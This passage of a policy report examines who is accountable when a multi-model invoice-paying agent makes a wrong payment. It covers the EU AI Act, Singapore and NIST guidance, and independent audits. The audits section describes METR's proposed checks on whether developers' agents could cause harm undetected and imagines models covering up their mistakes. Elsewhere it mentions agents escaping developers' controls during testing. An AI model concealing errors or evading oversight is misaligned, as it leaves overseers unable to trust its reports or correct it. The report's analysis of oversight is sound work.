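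Providers must supply this documentation without waiting for a request and update it for as long as the model is in use, for example when the maximum input size changes. This duty does not clearly require them to warn anyone before making a change, and a new filter may not affect any listed item.

The rules also leave gaps around the invoice agent's reader. Provider B published the reader's weights, so it may be exempt from documenting the model for integrators. The exemption applies only if the licence is genuinely free, information about the model's architecture and use is public, and the model is not powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The hosting company probably has no duty to document the model. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing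 power used for the original training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits takes a tiny fraction of that, so these rules would not require the host to tell anyone it had done so.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's interpretation of the rules is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what they mean.

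### How the AI Act applies to agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. In an answer to companies' questions, the European Commission says the Act's existing definitions of a model and a system cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". A model's ability to use tools or work independently can count towards a decision that it poses systemic risk. If it is found to pose such a risk, the provider has to evaluate the model, manage the risks and report serious incidents. Those reports go to the authorities, so an integrator might never see one about the model its agent uses for planning.

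An integrator's duties under the Act depend on what its agent does. The rules for high-risk systems require risk management, logs and human oversight in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement. The Commission has proposed delaying these rules by up to 16 months. Paying suppliers is probably not one of these areas, so the company could run its invoice agent with few duties under the Act. It would have many more if it used the same four models to screen job applicants.

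In December 2025 the European Commission announced that it would write guidelines in 2026 on the responsibilities of companies along the supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The guidelines could settle whether a provider must disclose error rates and what a host must disclose about the models it runs.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

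The May 2026 version of Singapore's framework is clearer about who is responsible. IMDA says that an organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does, even when other companies supply the parts. It recommends contracts that specify who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking suppliers for details of their agents' capabilities, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier will not provide these, the organisation can choose another supplier, build its own agent or give the agent less to do.

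A small company has little power to negotiate with a large model provider, so limiting what its agent can do may be its only realistic option. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Protected hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records every step, including blocked ones. The agent receives only reference numbers for employees, not their salaries or bank details. The case study describes the company's own product and gives no failure rates, but these limits do not depend on any disclosure by a model provider.

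The framework also recommends deciding who does what inside the organisation. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, the team that built an agent for drafting reports also watches for changes to the agent's models, so that users don't have to. In the invoice example, a specific person should be assigned to read provider A's announcements.

US guidance on agents is voluntary and at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on how agents identify themselves. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes NIST's guidelines as voluntary. In October NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises. Each agent should have an identity that can be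 traced to whoever launched it, and should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and it has yet to publish its practical guide. Such a record could prove which agent sent a mistaken payment, but it would have to name each component model to help identify which one made the mistake.

Two other NIST projects concern the models themselves. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices, which include telling the government, for when agents escape the developers' controls during training or testing. In July, NIST also began a programme that tests models on data it keeps secret. If NIST publishes the scores, integrators could be more confident that the models had not seen the questions before.

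### Independent assessment of providers

An outside assessor could check claims that an integrator must take on trust, such as how long a provider keeps invoices or whether it announces every change to its filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for private auditors to examine the most advanced developers, because companies are otherwise "grading their own homework". Current plans for such assessments mostly address dangers more serious than wrong payments.

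METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, has proposed that developers work with it to produce and share evidence about the AI they use internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training might hide evidence of worse problems.
- **Control:** whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
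- **Research:** how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

METR does not accept payment for this work, though some developers give it free use of their models. Taking part would be voluntary. METR has already reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026.

An integrator should treat a bad result as a warning. If METR found that a developer's models often covered up their mistakes, the invoice agent's builder would have another reason not to trust what the planner reports about its own lookups. A good result would be almost no evidence that the planner pays the right account.

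An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Provider A might be large enough to need one, but provider B, which makes a small model, might not. The audits are of developers, so they would not cover the agent or the company that hosts the reader. An integrator could use an audit to choose between providers, but would still have to test the models on invoices.

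### Who answers for one wrong payment

Suppose the security firm's reminder arrives and the company discovers that it sent $4,180 to a fraudster. The log shows that provider A's filter had passed the decision to the fallback model. Several things contributed to the loss:

| What contributed | Who could find it | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's record had no field for the note about a change of bank | Integrator | Integrator |
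| The filter mistook a harmless invoice for a request to help with an attack | Provider A (the integrator sees only that the model changed) | Provider A, or the integrator by holding such invoices for a person |
| The fallback ignored the mismatch between the accounts | Integrator, by replaying the decision | Provider A by improving the model, or the integrator by blocking mismatches in code |
| The reviewer did not receive the supplier file | Integrator | Integrator |
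| The bank did not compare the account holder's name with the supplier's | Integrator, by asking the bank | Bank |

The integrator can find most of these causes if it has kept complete logs. To learn whether the switch to the fallback mattered, it should replay the decision many times with each model, because either could get it right or wrong by chance. If the planner passed the invoice to a person in 19 of 20 replays and the fallback did so in only 8, the switch probably contributed. If both did equally badly, the switch probably made no difference.

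Finding the causes does not settle who should bear the loss. A notes field, a more accurate filter, a better fallback or a properly informed reviewer might each have prevented the payment, so the integrator and provider A could each correctly blame the other.

The company would normally still owe the security firm its $4,180. It could try to recover the money from provider A, but that would depend on their contract, and provider A is unlikely to have promised anything about account numbers. Within the company, the person who allowed the agent to pay without human approval should have to explain that decision. The integrator is also responsible for the cheapest fix, a list of approved accounts, which would have stopped this payment whatever the models did.

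Provider A would bear more responsibility if it had changed something without notice. Suppose it widens its filter, and the share of invoices that go to the fallback rises from 1% to 10%. If the fallback misdirects one in 100 of them and the reviewer catches none, wrong payments from the fallback rise from one to 10 per 10,000 invoices. At 50,000 invoices a year, that is about one wrong payment a week. If suppliers take a month to complain, the company will have made about four before it hears of the first.

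Provider A could see its filter triggering more often but would know nothing about the payments. The integrator could detect this change by counting model names, because the fallback would handle 19 of about 190 invoices per working day instead of two. If provider A had altered the planner's hidden prompt instead, the names would have stayed the same, and the integrator would have to rely on its daily replay of stored invoices, which could easily miss an increase of this size.

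### Which duties belong with providers

The best argument for placing more duties on providers is that only they know about many of the changes that matter. It is also cheaper for one provider to publish a test result than for thousands of integrators to repeat the test. Because so many agents use three model families, a rule for a few companies would help most integrators. Staufer and colleagues consider voluntary reporting insufficient and suggest that structured requirements may be necessary. They would need to be specific, because a provider could complete every item in Annex XII and still tell an integrator very little about how well its model works.

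The argument for holding integrators responsible is that they decide what the agent may do. Provider A sells the same model to novelists and accounts departments, and cannot know that one wrong answer will cost a particular customer $4,180. If it had to refund every wrong payment, integrators would have less reason to build a list of approved accounts, and provider A might ban automated payments in its terms. But a small company may not be able to afford thorough tests, and no integrator can prepare for a change it cannot detect.

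These arguments are compatible because they support different duties. Providers should have to announce changes to models, filters and routing, and publish error rates for common roles such as reading documents and calling tools. Integrators should be responsible for the payments, but a provider should share the loss when it breaks a specific promise, for example by changing a model it sold as a fixed version.

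Hosts need the same duty to inform as providers. A rule that covered only providers would leave the invoice agent's builder without a right to know the precision at which its invoice-reading model runs. Until the law changes, the integrator can ask for these commitments in its contracts. If a provider or host refuses, the integrator should state in the safety case that it holds only if the model has not changed, and should limit how much the agent can pay before a person checks.
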